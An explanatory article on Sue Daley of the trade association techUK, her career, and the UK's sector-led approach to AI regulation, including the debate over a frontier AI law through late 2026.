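# Sue Daley of techUK on AI regulation in the UK

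## Sue Daley, techUK and the UK's approach to regulating AI

Sue Daley is director of technology and innovation at techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association, which lobbies government for its members. She has publicly backed the UK's approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI), in which existing regulators, such as those for finance and communications, apply a shared set of principles in their own fields. The UK has no single AI regulator and no general AI law. The government set out this approach in a March 2023 white paper, a policy document that often comes before legislation, and Daley welcomed it on techUK's behalf the same day.

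Daley speaks on techUK's behalf as a professional representative, so her statements about AI are not necessarily her personal views. Several colleagues also speak for the association, often on the same subjects.

### Career

Daley came to technology from politics. She took a degree in history and American studies and a master's in international relations, and joined GJW, a political consultancy in Westminster, in January 2000. In Archives of IT's *Sue Daley* (2019), an oral-history interview with Richard Sharpe, who has covered the IT industry since the 1970s, she described starting at the bottom, in parliamentary monitoring, which meant following events in Parliament, reading Hansard (the official record of debates) and reporting to clients. She helped on campaigns about pet passports, social care and defence before joining a new team on e-business. The dotcom crash was just ending, and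 companies wanted to know how online trade and future data rules would affect them.

She then spent about four years as a senior policy adviser at the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which lobbies for British business in general. She helped run its e-business council, where utilities, retailers and other traditional companies tried to work out how IT would affect them. In January 2007 she moved to Symantec, the security software company behind Norton antivirus, as government relations manager for the UK and Ireland. Symantec already had government relations staff in Brussels, but she was the first in the UK and built the role from scratch. She left in October 2012.

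Daley joined techUK in January 2015, and her first task was to start a programme on cloud computing and big data, according to London Tech Week's *Sue Daley OBE*. Her job titles have since changed with the industry's focus. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) lists her as Head of Big Data, Cloud and Mobile, and a comment from her that techUK issued in May 2018 lists her as Head of Cloud, Data and AI. She was an associate director by May 2019 and a director by March 2023. Her brief now covers AI, cloud, data, quantum computing, semiconductors, digital identity and digital ethics, which is the study and practice of deciding how technology should be built and used where there is no law or the law is unclear.

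She has also held several public roles, most of which are listed in *Sue Daley*, a 2026 speaker biography from London Tech Week. She co-chaired the government's National Data Strategy Forum until July 2024 and was a member of the Independent Future of Compute Review. She received an OBE for services to the technology industry in the 2025 New Year Honours, and the Technology Secretary appointed her to the government's Women in Tech Taskforce in December 2025. She sits on the government's Smart Data Council, the Bank of England's AI Consortium, and advisory groups at the Satellite Applications Catapult and at BSI, the national standards body. The Bank of England seat is the most relevant to AI regulation, because the Bank is one of the existing regulators on which the UK approach depends. Such roles are ordinary for a senior figure at a trade association, but they mean that she sits on bodies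 that advise the government her employer lobbies.

### techUK and its members

Katherine Holden, who then led techUK's work on data analytics, AI and digital identity, told peers in October 2023 that techUK was the largest technology trade association in the UK (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said it had around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, and that about two-thirds were small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). techUK later told a parliamentary inquiry into industrial strategy that it had about 1,100 members, which together employed 1.1 million people and had a combined turnover of £329 billion in 2023.

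On these figures, the average member has about 1,000 staff, four times the usual ceiling for an SME. If two-thirds of members are still SMEs, and each has 249 employees, the most the usual definition allows, they would account for only about a sixth of the total workforce. So although most of techUK's members are small firms, large firms employ most of the members' staff. Headcount doesn't show which members have more influence over techUK's positions.

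At least one of the large members seems to be a major AI developer. techUK (2026) appears to count Amazon Web Services and Cisco as members in its account of evidence to MPs on a cyber security bill, and Amazon builds its own large AI models. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are members. Their membership would affect how to interpret techUK's views on rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because those rules would apply to only a handful of developers.

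techUK keeps a public list of what it thinks its lobbying has achieved. It points to its open letter on electronic invoicing, after which the government committed in the Budget to mandatory e-invoicing by 2029. It also says that its recommendations underpin the government's first digital inclusion strategy, and it now has a seat on the Digital Inclusion Action Committee and co-chairs the committee's industry sub-group. Lobby groups have good reason to claim credit, and the order of events doesn't prove that the letter led to the e-invoicing commitment. But the examples give a fair picture of how techUK works. It agrees a position with its members, presses ministers to adopt it, and then helps to carry it out.

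### Speaking for an industry

In 2019 Sharpe suggested to Daley that a degree in history and American studies could tell her little about cloud computing, and asked where her understanding came from. Daley said she learned by talking to business leaders, technologists and people who could see their own companies changing. She said she then acted as a "translator", explaining technical matters in a way that an MP or a parliamentary committee could use. On this account, her knowledge of the technology comes mainly from the companies that make or buy it, which should make her well informed about what businesses see coming but is a less obvious way to find out what they have missed.

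The response to the 2016 Brexit referendum shows how a position forms. Daley and her colleagues began calling industry leaders the day after the result, and she spent about two weeks on the phone. The priorities she took from those calls were access to skilled workers, long-term replacement of EU innovation funding, and the free flow of data between the UK and the EU. She told Sharpe that data flows mattered most "to me, and to the industry that I look after", which makes her own priorities hard to distinguish from the industry's.

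Asked for the biggest mistake of her career, Daley recalled taking one colleague's advice on the problems in a particular area and presenting it as "our position". The advice was biased and did not reflect what others in the field thought. She had suspected this but had not followed it up. She concluded that anyone who represents an industry has to reflect everyone's views.

Sharpe also challenged Daley by saying that bodies like techUK are always optimistic about the future. She conceded that there were "really profound issues" to deal with, including public trust in how organisations use data. When he asked whether Twitter and Facebook are platforms or publishers, she replied that the choice was not clear-cut and that online services can differ greatly from one another. He remarked that many of her answers were very nuanced, and she said that this was part of her job and part of who she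 is.

Her public statements are therefore good evidence of what techUK's members can agree on, but weak evidence of what she privately believes. She may well hold every view she has voiced for the association, but her duty to reflect all the members would lead her to say much the same if she had doubts. That duty probably affects the content of techUK's positions too. Because they have to suit both Amazon and a ten-person start-up, they will tend to favour things both can accept, such as proportionate rules and well-funded regulators. They are likely to be vaguer where members' interests differ, for example over how much responsibility the developer of a model should bear for what a smaller firm builds with it.

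### Who testifies for techUK

Daley's only known appearance as a parliamentary committee witness for techUK was in October 2015, when she spoke to the Commons Science and Technology Committee about big data, mainly the shortage of people with the right skills.

Daley's colleagues at techUK gave evidence when committees examined AI governance. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Holden as techUK's witness on 25 January 2023, two months before the white paper. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records that Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, gave evidence on the white paper on 13 June. He spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers without a select committee's powers. Neil Ross, associate director for policy, appears in the European Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), from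 a session on regulation after Brexit on 12 July. Holden returned on 17 October to tell the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that techUK supported the government's approach, provided that regulators got the money and skills to carry it out.

The pattern has continued since then. UK Parliament's *Neil Ross* lists another transcript of his evidence for techUK, dated 23 April 2024. Walker spoke on industrial strategy on 4 March 2025, as recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025) summarises a Home Affairs Committee session on digital identity on 18 November 2025, where Laura Foster represented techUK. Walker spoke on AI and copyright on 9 December 2025, as recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025).

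UK Parliament's *techUK*, a register of the posts from which the association's staff have given evidence, does not rule out another appearance by Daley, because it is incomplete. It omits the post she held in October 2015, when she certainly did testify. Her title as director is also absent, but the register does include an unnamed "Associate Director, Tech and Innovation". Daley was an associate director in 2019, but the association lists Foster under almost exactly that title, so the entry is more likely to be Foster's.

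According to techUK (2026), Daley chaired an Uber-sponsored panel on self-driving vehicles and the future of transport at techUK's 2026 policy conference, where Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, also spoke. Daley was also on the London Tech Week programme on 9 June 2026, for a session on whether quantum computing will drive the next breakthroughs in AI.

Holden's testimony is therefore the fullest oral statement of techUK's case on AI regulation. Although the words are Holden's, they have some bearing on Daley, because the work Daley leads includes AI, data and digital identity, and the two were presumably working from the same agreed position.

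### The AI white paper

The policy that both women were defending is the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has been responsible for UK AI policy since 2023. DSIT published the white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", on 29 March 2023. Its drafters described AI by two characteristics, adaptability and autonomy, and avoided naming particular techniques. As techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023) noted, that description takes in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Five principles apply to AI in every sector:

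1. Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack, and those responsible should keep its risks under review.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, in as much detail as the risk warrants, how it reaches its decisions.
3. Fairness: a system should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate against them unfairly.
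4. Accountability and governance: identifiable people or companies should answer for what a system does.
5. Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The government introduced the principles on a non-statutory basis, meaning that Parliament passed no law to bring them into force. The government said it wanted to avoid hampering innovation. Legislation might follow, but only after careful consideration and when parliamentary time allowed. The principles gave regulators no new powers and companies no new legal duties. Companies are bound by the law that regulators already enforce, and the principles are guidance on how to apply that law to AI.

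If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority would look at how the bank treats its customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office would look at how it handles their personal data. Both would consider the fairness principle, but each would interpret it through its own legislation, and their interpretations might differ. The same problem could arise across the more than 95 regulators that Holden counted for the Lords committee, many of which have little experience of AI, so some coordination is clearly needed.

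The white paper proposed a central function, a government team to coordinate regulators, watch for new risks and find gaps that no regulator covers. DSIT set a timetable for building it. Within six months the government would respond to its consultation, issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance and publish a roadmap, which would also cover a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new products. Within twelve months the government would encourage regulators to publish their own guidance and propose a way to monitor whether the arrangement was working. It would deliver the first central functions after that. DSIT left open whether they should stay inside government or pass to an independent body, and techUK later argued for independence.

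The EU, by contrast, regulates AI through a single binding statute, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Companies that break the Act face fines, but ignoring the UK's five principles leads to a penalty only if the company also breaks an existing law.

techUK said that the white paper reflected its own recommendations for a coordinated approach that varies by context, and DSIT included a techUK quote in its press release. Agreement between the two proves little about who persuaded whom. Daley's own welcome supported the plan and attached a demand to it: the government "must now prioritise building the necessary regulatory capacity, expertise, and coordination". In a system with no AI law and no AI regulator, those are most of what there is to build.

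## Should existing regulators govern AI? Her case and the case against

A year before the white paper, techUK published much of the argument that Daley would later make for it. *Governance for an AI future*, a short position paper from March 2022, asked the government to match rules to the level of risk and to clarify when in an AI system's life someone should deal with each risk. It also called for a market in AI assurance, meaning the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems, and asked the government not to add rules that repeated or contradicted existing ones.

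The government published its first proposals on 18 July 2022. They already contained the approach that the white paper later adopted, with six principles instead of five. In techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), Daley welcomed their attention to the context in which people use AI and their aim of avoiding duplication or contradiction between regulatory regimes. She asked ministers to finish the white paper, because companies wanted certainty and were already adapting to other countries' proposals. The government had planned to publish it by the end of 2022 but did so in March 2023, when Daley also called for regulatory capacity, expertise and coordination.

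Her third statement followed the government's response to the white paper consultation, in February 2024. Daley (2024), in *The UK’s strategy for AI regulation and responsible development*, still supported the approach, but she wrote that "principles alone are not enough" and that the government must "work at pace". She described the £10 million it had set aside for regulators as significant funding, and accepted that AI might need more regulation in future. Her position hardly moved between 2022 and 2024, though her emphasis shifted from asking for a plan to asking the government to carry it out.

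### Why techUK prefers existing regulators

Daley's statements are brief. The reasoning behind them is clearer in the evidence that Katherine Holden and Neil Ross gave to Parliament in 2023.

The argument starts from the claim that an AI system's risk depends on its use. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that using a language model to write poetry carries very different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment. A single set of rules for the model would probably be too strict for the poetry or too lax for the medicine. Critics of the UK approach accept this point.

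Holden thought the bodies already overseeing those uses should judge the risks. She told the Science and Technology Committee in January that regulators understand how companies deploy AI in their sectors, what harm it can do there and which rules already apply. That puts them in the best position to see where the rules fall short.

New regulation might also duplicate or contradict existing rules, as Daley had warned. Holden said that a mass of overlapping guidance, regulation and standards was already confusing techUK's smaller members and stifling innovation. The complaint is fair, but this overlap exists without a central AI regulator. Such a regulator could reduce the overlap if its rules replaced existing guidance, or increase it if they were added to that guidance.

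The last step in Daley's argument was that timely and certain rules would give people more confidence in AI, so more of them would adopt it and the economy would grow. Holden told MPs that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% by the end of 2030, a figure she attributed to research for the government. The MP Aaron Bell pointed out that this meant about an extra 1% of growth every year and asked how much growth AI had produced so far, but she did not have a figure to hand.

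This is the weakest part of the case, partly because of techUK's own evidence. Ross told the European Scrutiny Committee that regulation was "a small part of that calculation" when companies decide where to locate, alongside skills, infrastructure, access to markets and tax, though he later stressed that he was not dismissing it. Certainty is also hard to reconcile with flexibility, which techUK values too. Holden praised the UK approach in October because it could change with the technology, while the EU had been "scrambling around" to update its draft law after generative AI arrived. Principles without legal force are easy to change, so a company can't be sure they will stay the same.

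### The conditions

techUK never argued that the approach would work by itself. In January Holden asked for regulators with enough capacity, formal structures to coordinate them, an effective assurance market and compatibility with other countries' rules. She also wanted the government to map existing regulation, to show where it overlapped and where it left gaps. The advantage of using existing bodies, she said, was speed: no Bill had to go through Parliament, so "we can start tomorrow".

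By October she was more specific about coordination. She wanted the central function to set a common definition of high-risk AI, because regulators working from different definitions would cause a lot of confusion. She also wanted it to be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament, so it could continue through elections and changes of brief. She conceded that independence would take more money and parliamentary time. She admitted that some regulators had not even thought about how AI affected their work, but thought others, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, were well advanced.

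Ross gave MPs a shorter version in July, saying that the UK's approach seemed to be the right one, "certainly compared with the EU’s approach", but that regulators had to be well resourced. He also defended people's right to have an automated decision reviewed. The government had asked whether to remove that right, and the industry had said no, arguing that people would lose faith in systems that offered no redress and companies would then struggle to sell them.

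### The case against

Michael Birtwistle, who sat beside Ross in July and Holden in October, is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how AI and data affect people and society. He saw much merit in regulating AI close to the point of use, and told MPs that an algorithm that recommends Netflix shows needs fewer rules than one that recommends prisoners for parole. But he objected that this works only if regulators cover every important use and have the money and powers to act. The institute's research strongly indicated that the UK did not yet meet those conditions.

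Birtwistle told peers that no regulator covered recruitment or employment, and that none covered benefits or tax administration in central government. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator, later gave an example involving the tax authority. On 4 February 2026 she told an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, how HM Revenue and Customs had tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). In 63% of the cases, the people had not left permanently. The data could miss a return across the Irish land border, for example.

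Birtwistle also doubted that regulators would apply principles with so little legal force. The white paper raised the possibility of a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. He called this "very minimalistic" and said some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested making regulators report to Parliament against measurable objectives.

Even a willing regulator might lack the powers it needs. Holden told peers that many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, and cited the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She wanted a central review of the risks before anyone gave regulators more powers. Birtwistle replied that perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, had sufficient powers, and that dozens of others lagged behind. Ostmann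 added that some regulators cannot write their own rules, some have little power to demand information, and some have to go to court to enforce anything.

Finally, most regulators oversee the organisation that uses an AI system and have no authority over the company that built it. Birtwistle gave the example of a medical device built on a general-purpose model. The medicines regulator could require the developer to make the model non-discriminatory for that device, but it could not require the same for the model's other uses.

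Holden did not dispute that recruitment had no regulator when a peer invited her to respond. She said the central function was important because nothing like it existed. The two witnesses therefore agreed on many of the problems, and both thought the funding and coordination were still to come. Birtwistle's case was stronger on coverage, because a regulator's knowledge of its own sector does not help in sectors that have no regulator.

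### An example: software that sifts job applications

Hiring is one example of this gap. In January 2023, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, reminded MPs that a hiring algorithm at Amazon had favoured men over women with otherwise identical CVs. On 29 October 2025, Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that every business could now buy off-the-shelf software to scan CVs, often built on a large language model (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

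Suppose a retailer buys one of these tools, and it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. At least two regulators have a role:

- The EHRC enforces the Equality Act, which bans discrimination by private and public employers. Stephenson told the committee that it has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system with discriminatory results.
- The ICO enforces data protection law, which applies because a CV is personal data. The law requires safeguards when an organisation makes automated decisions about people. The ICO has issued guidance on bias in AI and is preparing a code on automated decisions.

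The Human Rights Act adds little here because it binds public bodies, and the retailer is a private company. But discrimination in hiring is unlawful whether a manager or software does it. Critics who say that hiring has no regulator mean only that no body has the job of supervising recruitment.

That law is hard to use. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her CV. Even if she finds out, she can't see how it scored the men, which is the evidence a discrimination claim needs. The retailer might also say that a recruiter made the final decision. Osborne had warned MPs that companies could get round AI rules this way, by having a "human dummy" rubber-stamp the machine's choices.

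She could go to court, but that is expensive. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. The EHRC supported his case, which he could not otherwise have afforded. Birtwistle said legal analysis commissioned by his institute had found that, for most people in most cases, the mechanisms for enforcing such rights would not work.

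Existing regulators can also have difficulty holding the suppliers of AI tools to account. Birtwistle told MPs in 2023 that the EHRC looks at whether an organisation has met its duty, not at who supplied the technology or what they built it on. If a hundred employers bought the same faulty tool, the EHRC might have to pursue them one by one. The ICO is better placed because its remit covers the use of personal data, including in training a model, but its concern is data protection, not fair hiring as such. Neither body can refuse approval for a tool before it goes on sale, although organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data.

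### Ten million pounds

Daley's first condition in 2023 was that regulators have enough capacity. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI, which techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* described as a fund for new tools and research. Holden had counted more than 95 regulators, so an equal split would have given each about £105,000 at most, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year.

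Many regulators have little to do with AI, so an equal split was never likely. The government asked just under 15 of them to publish AI plans, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* later reported that at least 13 have a role in AI. Split among that many, the money comes to roughly £700,000 each, which is more useful but still modest for a regulator expected to examine complex systems across a whole sector.

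techUK's own evidence offers a better yardstick. In October 2023 Birtwistle told peers that regulators in comparable fields, such as aviation and medicines, received tens of millions of pounds a year, and that the government should plan for AI on that scale. A peer asked for a figure, and Holden said that this seemed to be "the ballpark". Four months later the government announced £10 million in total, and Daley called it significant. techUK did ask how and where the government would allocate the money, but the sum was well short of what its own witness had thought necessary.

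Such a sum could make little difference, as the EHRC's budget shows. Stephenson said that the budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum the EHRC needed for its legal functions. She described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. The EHRC had taken on extra work in that time, including gender pay gap reporting, and expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. She said that capacity was a bigger problem than powers in dealing with discrimination by AI.

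Ofcom is much better resourced. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the same session that it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The ICO was also gaining powers under a 2025 data law to compel witnesses and demand technical reports. In 2023, Holden had named both among the more advanced regulators, so the unevenness she described was still there more than two years later.

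### What had arrived by 2026

The government had promised to respond to the white paper consultation within six months but took more than ten. The February 2024 response gave techUK some of what it wanted, including initial guidance for regulators, the central function and a deadline of 30 April 2024 for the first regulators' AI plans. techUK's chief executive welcomed it and called on the government to get the central function running and identify gaps in the regulatory system.

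Two years later, the government had still not produced a full account of those gaps. The Commons science committee had asked for one in 2023, as Holden had. On 25 February 2026 its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether it was complete. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis of gaps across AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He said that the government looked for gaps one harm at a time, and had found that some chatbots fell outside online safety law and sought powers to bring them in. That approach is defensible for fixing known problems but less suited to finding problems that fall between departments. Narayan could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their gaps.

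The government had said it would discuss regulators' future AI capacity with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC. Narayan told MPs and peers that the government had recently announced an AI capability fund for regulators.

The approach had also not been especially fast. Holden gave live facial recognition as an example in January 2023, and thought the government could soon bring the relevant regulators together to agree rules for it. In February 2026, Stephenson said that the technology had first come into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

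The central function did not get the independence techUK wanted either. After a new prime minister took office in July 2026, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replaced DSIT, and Narayan's post moved to that department and the Cabinet Office. Holden had wanted a body that could keep working through this kind of change.

### The committee's verdict

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation, the job the government had given the central function. It also found that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even when those organisations were badly placed to spot the risks. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo, in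 *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), counted 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, and the government had until mid-November to respond.

The regulators had been less enthusiastic about a new body. Stephenson told the committee that the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together. Breeze could not immediately think of anything that Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC all failed to cover, and he wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom where it had the expertise. Their views are probably the best recent evidence for Daley's side, although regulators have an interest in keeping their remits. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which can also do great good or great damage, and said that nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator.

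The committee's plan overlaps with techUK's position more than its call for a new law suggests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed lighter duties for low-risk systems and obligations at every stage of an AI system's life. In 2022, techUK had asked for risk tiers and attention to a system's whole life. The committee also wanted an independent body to monitor risks, and Holden had asked for an independent central function in 2023. They differ mainly on enforcement. Holden's central function would have coordinated other regulators, while the committee's body could set codes of practice and punish companies itself.

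Under the committee's plan, the employer would have to tell the rejected job applicant that it had used AI if the system could significantly affect her, and a recruiter's nominal presence would not count as meaningful human involvement. The supplier would separately have to check the software for unacceptable risks to human rights. If the law classed the tool as high-risk, the supplier would need approval before selling it.

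## Frontier AI: the Bletchley summit, a promised law and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Existing regulators can check how a bank or an employer uses an AI system, but none is responsible for checking a frontier model before its developer releases it. The UK government took up that problem in November 2023, when it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Julian David, techUK's chief executive, attended the summit, and Holden interviewed him about it afterwards, according to techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024).

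### The Bletchley summit

Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration calling for joint work to understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI. Governments and leading developers also agreed a plan for testing models before and after release. To do its share, the UK set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. No law required companies to take part. techUK said in *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) that ministers would be happy with the result but that "the proof will be in how these initial agreements and forums develop".

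A fuller response came two weeks later. Holden (2023), in *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, applauded the UK for taking the lead and agreed that discussion of long-term, existential risks should continue. But she wanted ministers to deal with "Here and Now" issues as well, and gave them three urgent tasks for the rest of the year:

1. Publish a roadmap for the AI white paper, with a timeline and an explanation of how regulators would apply the principles and decide which uses were high-risk.
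2. Explain how the central function would work, and give it enough money and expertise to start.
3. Fund regulators to carry out their new roles.

All three would have strengthened the sector-led approach without putting a duty on developers of frontier models. Holden did not say whether voluntary testing was enough. The government answered in February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation.

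Daley is not known to have commented publicly on the Bletchley summit, and she has said very little about frontier AI. techUK lists her beneath Holden's article, though not as an author. She was more visible in February 2025, when she moderated two panels at the British Library in London during the follow-up summit in Paris. According to techUK's *AI Safety Summit* (2025), the first panel covered AI adoption across the economy and the second covered AI in public services. Kanishka Narayan, who later became AI minister, was on the first panel.

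Daley came closest to discussing frontier AI regulation in early 2024, when she wrote that AI technologies "may also require additional layers of regulation and oversight in the future". This leaves room for a frontier AI law but does not call for one. She did not say which technologies she meant, who would have to follow the new rules or what would trigger them. The risks she named next were deepfakes, bias, effects on jobs and intellectual property, which are mostly "here and now" issues.

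It was also close to government policy at the time. In the consultation response Daley was writing about, ministers accepted that developers of the most capable models might eventually need binding requirements, but they wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

### A promised law

The main dispute is whether those developers should have binding legal duties now. The duties might include giving the government access to a model before release, reporting serious incidents, or holding back a model that fails a safety test.

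Labour promised such a law in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the election, had already told the BBC that a "statutory code" would make companies share their safety test data with the government, as UKTN's *King’s Speech* recounted. But the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, included no AI bill and said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models.

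techUK's *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth* described the missing bill as a "notable absence", because people had expected a narrow one on frontier models. David asked for close collaboration with industry on any new AI law, and for the right balance between new laws and economic growth. He neither supported nor opposed binding duties, on which techUK's large and small members might well disagree.

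By September 2024, press reports suggested that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from government. Kyle had promised in July to launch a consultation "shortly". The consultation had still not appeared in September 2025, when the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney listed the missed promises in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). She had asked the government for a date and received a general statement about regulators. She also quoted the science minister, Lord Vallance, repeating word for word Kyle's commitment from a year earlier.

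The next King's Speech came in May 2026. techUK welcomed the "more expansive objectives" of the new programme in a short summary, *The King’s Speech* (2026), which did not mention frontier AI.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, said he would use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. His ministers were less keen on a domestic law. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or escape human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that John Buyers, a partner at the law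 firm CMS, thought this overstated English law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that risk does not amount to a ban.

On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers wanted to see whether the bill could help them learn about serious AI incidents and near misses.

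A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make later under an Act. In February, techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) had welcomed the bill's intent but complained that it left "substantial detail" to such rules.

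Two other proposals in Parliament went further. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own amendment to the cyber bill, which would give the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and to close data centres during a threat to national security. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) quoted him calling the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. They would be most useful against a system running in Britain, since ministers can't switch off data centres in other countries.

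The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a criminal offence, restrict work on its precursors and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that these rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

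On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law outright. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he told the BBC the UK might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. More than two years after the manifesto, there was no frontier AI law and no government bill for one. Neither Daley nor techUK has a known public position on Reynolds's remarks, the shutdown powers or the superintelligence ban.

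### The case for binding duties

Under the present arrangement, a developer lets the AI Security Institute test a new model, the institute reports its findings, and the developer decides how to respond. The developer can delay, restrict or withdraw access without breaking any law.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the group of MPs that oversees Reynolds's department, examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety.

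The last of these is probably the most serious. If the institute finds that a model can break into hospital networks, but the company concludes that its safeguards are good enough, the company can release the model anyway. The committee thought that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release.

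Supporters of a law can also argue that it would require little beyond what companies have already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 major companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set limits on the risk they would tolerate, and have a procedure ready in case a model exceeded those limits. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, described these promises as a good starting point for legislation and proposed exempting developers with few resources, at least at first. Such a law would also duplicate little of what sector regulators do, because they mostly oversee how organisations use AI. techUK's usual complaint about overlapping rules therefore has less force here than against a general AI law.

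Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from people who share techUK's interest in adoption. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call for cross-industry AI legislation* quoted a speaker as saying, "Businesses don’t fear regulation. They fear uncertainty." Daley has also argued that certainty helps companies adopt AI, but she concluded that ministers should get on with the sector-led approach.

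### The case against

A UK law might not apply to the leading AI models. The committee acknowledged that companies based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of them. Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A British duty to test a model before release is too late to help once a developer in another country has published it.

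A law could also tie companies to the wrong tests. The Tony Blair Institute's paper backed careful preparation of a narrow bill, but found no agreement on which risks were most urgent or how best to measure them. It proposed leaving the technical details out of the Act so that they could change. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic and a contributor to the paper, also asked for flexibility.

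techUK could easily share the paper's objection to a narrow scope. A frontier bill would do nothing for regulators short of money and, according to the paper, would be justified only if the government also addressed their funding. The paper contrasted the regulators' £10 million with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute.

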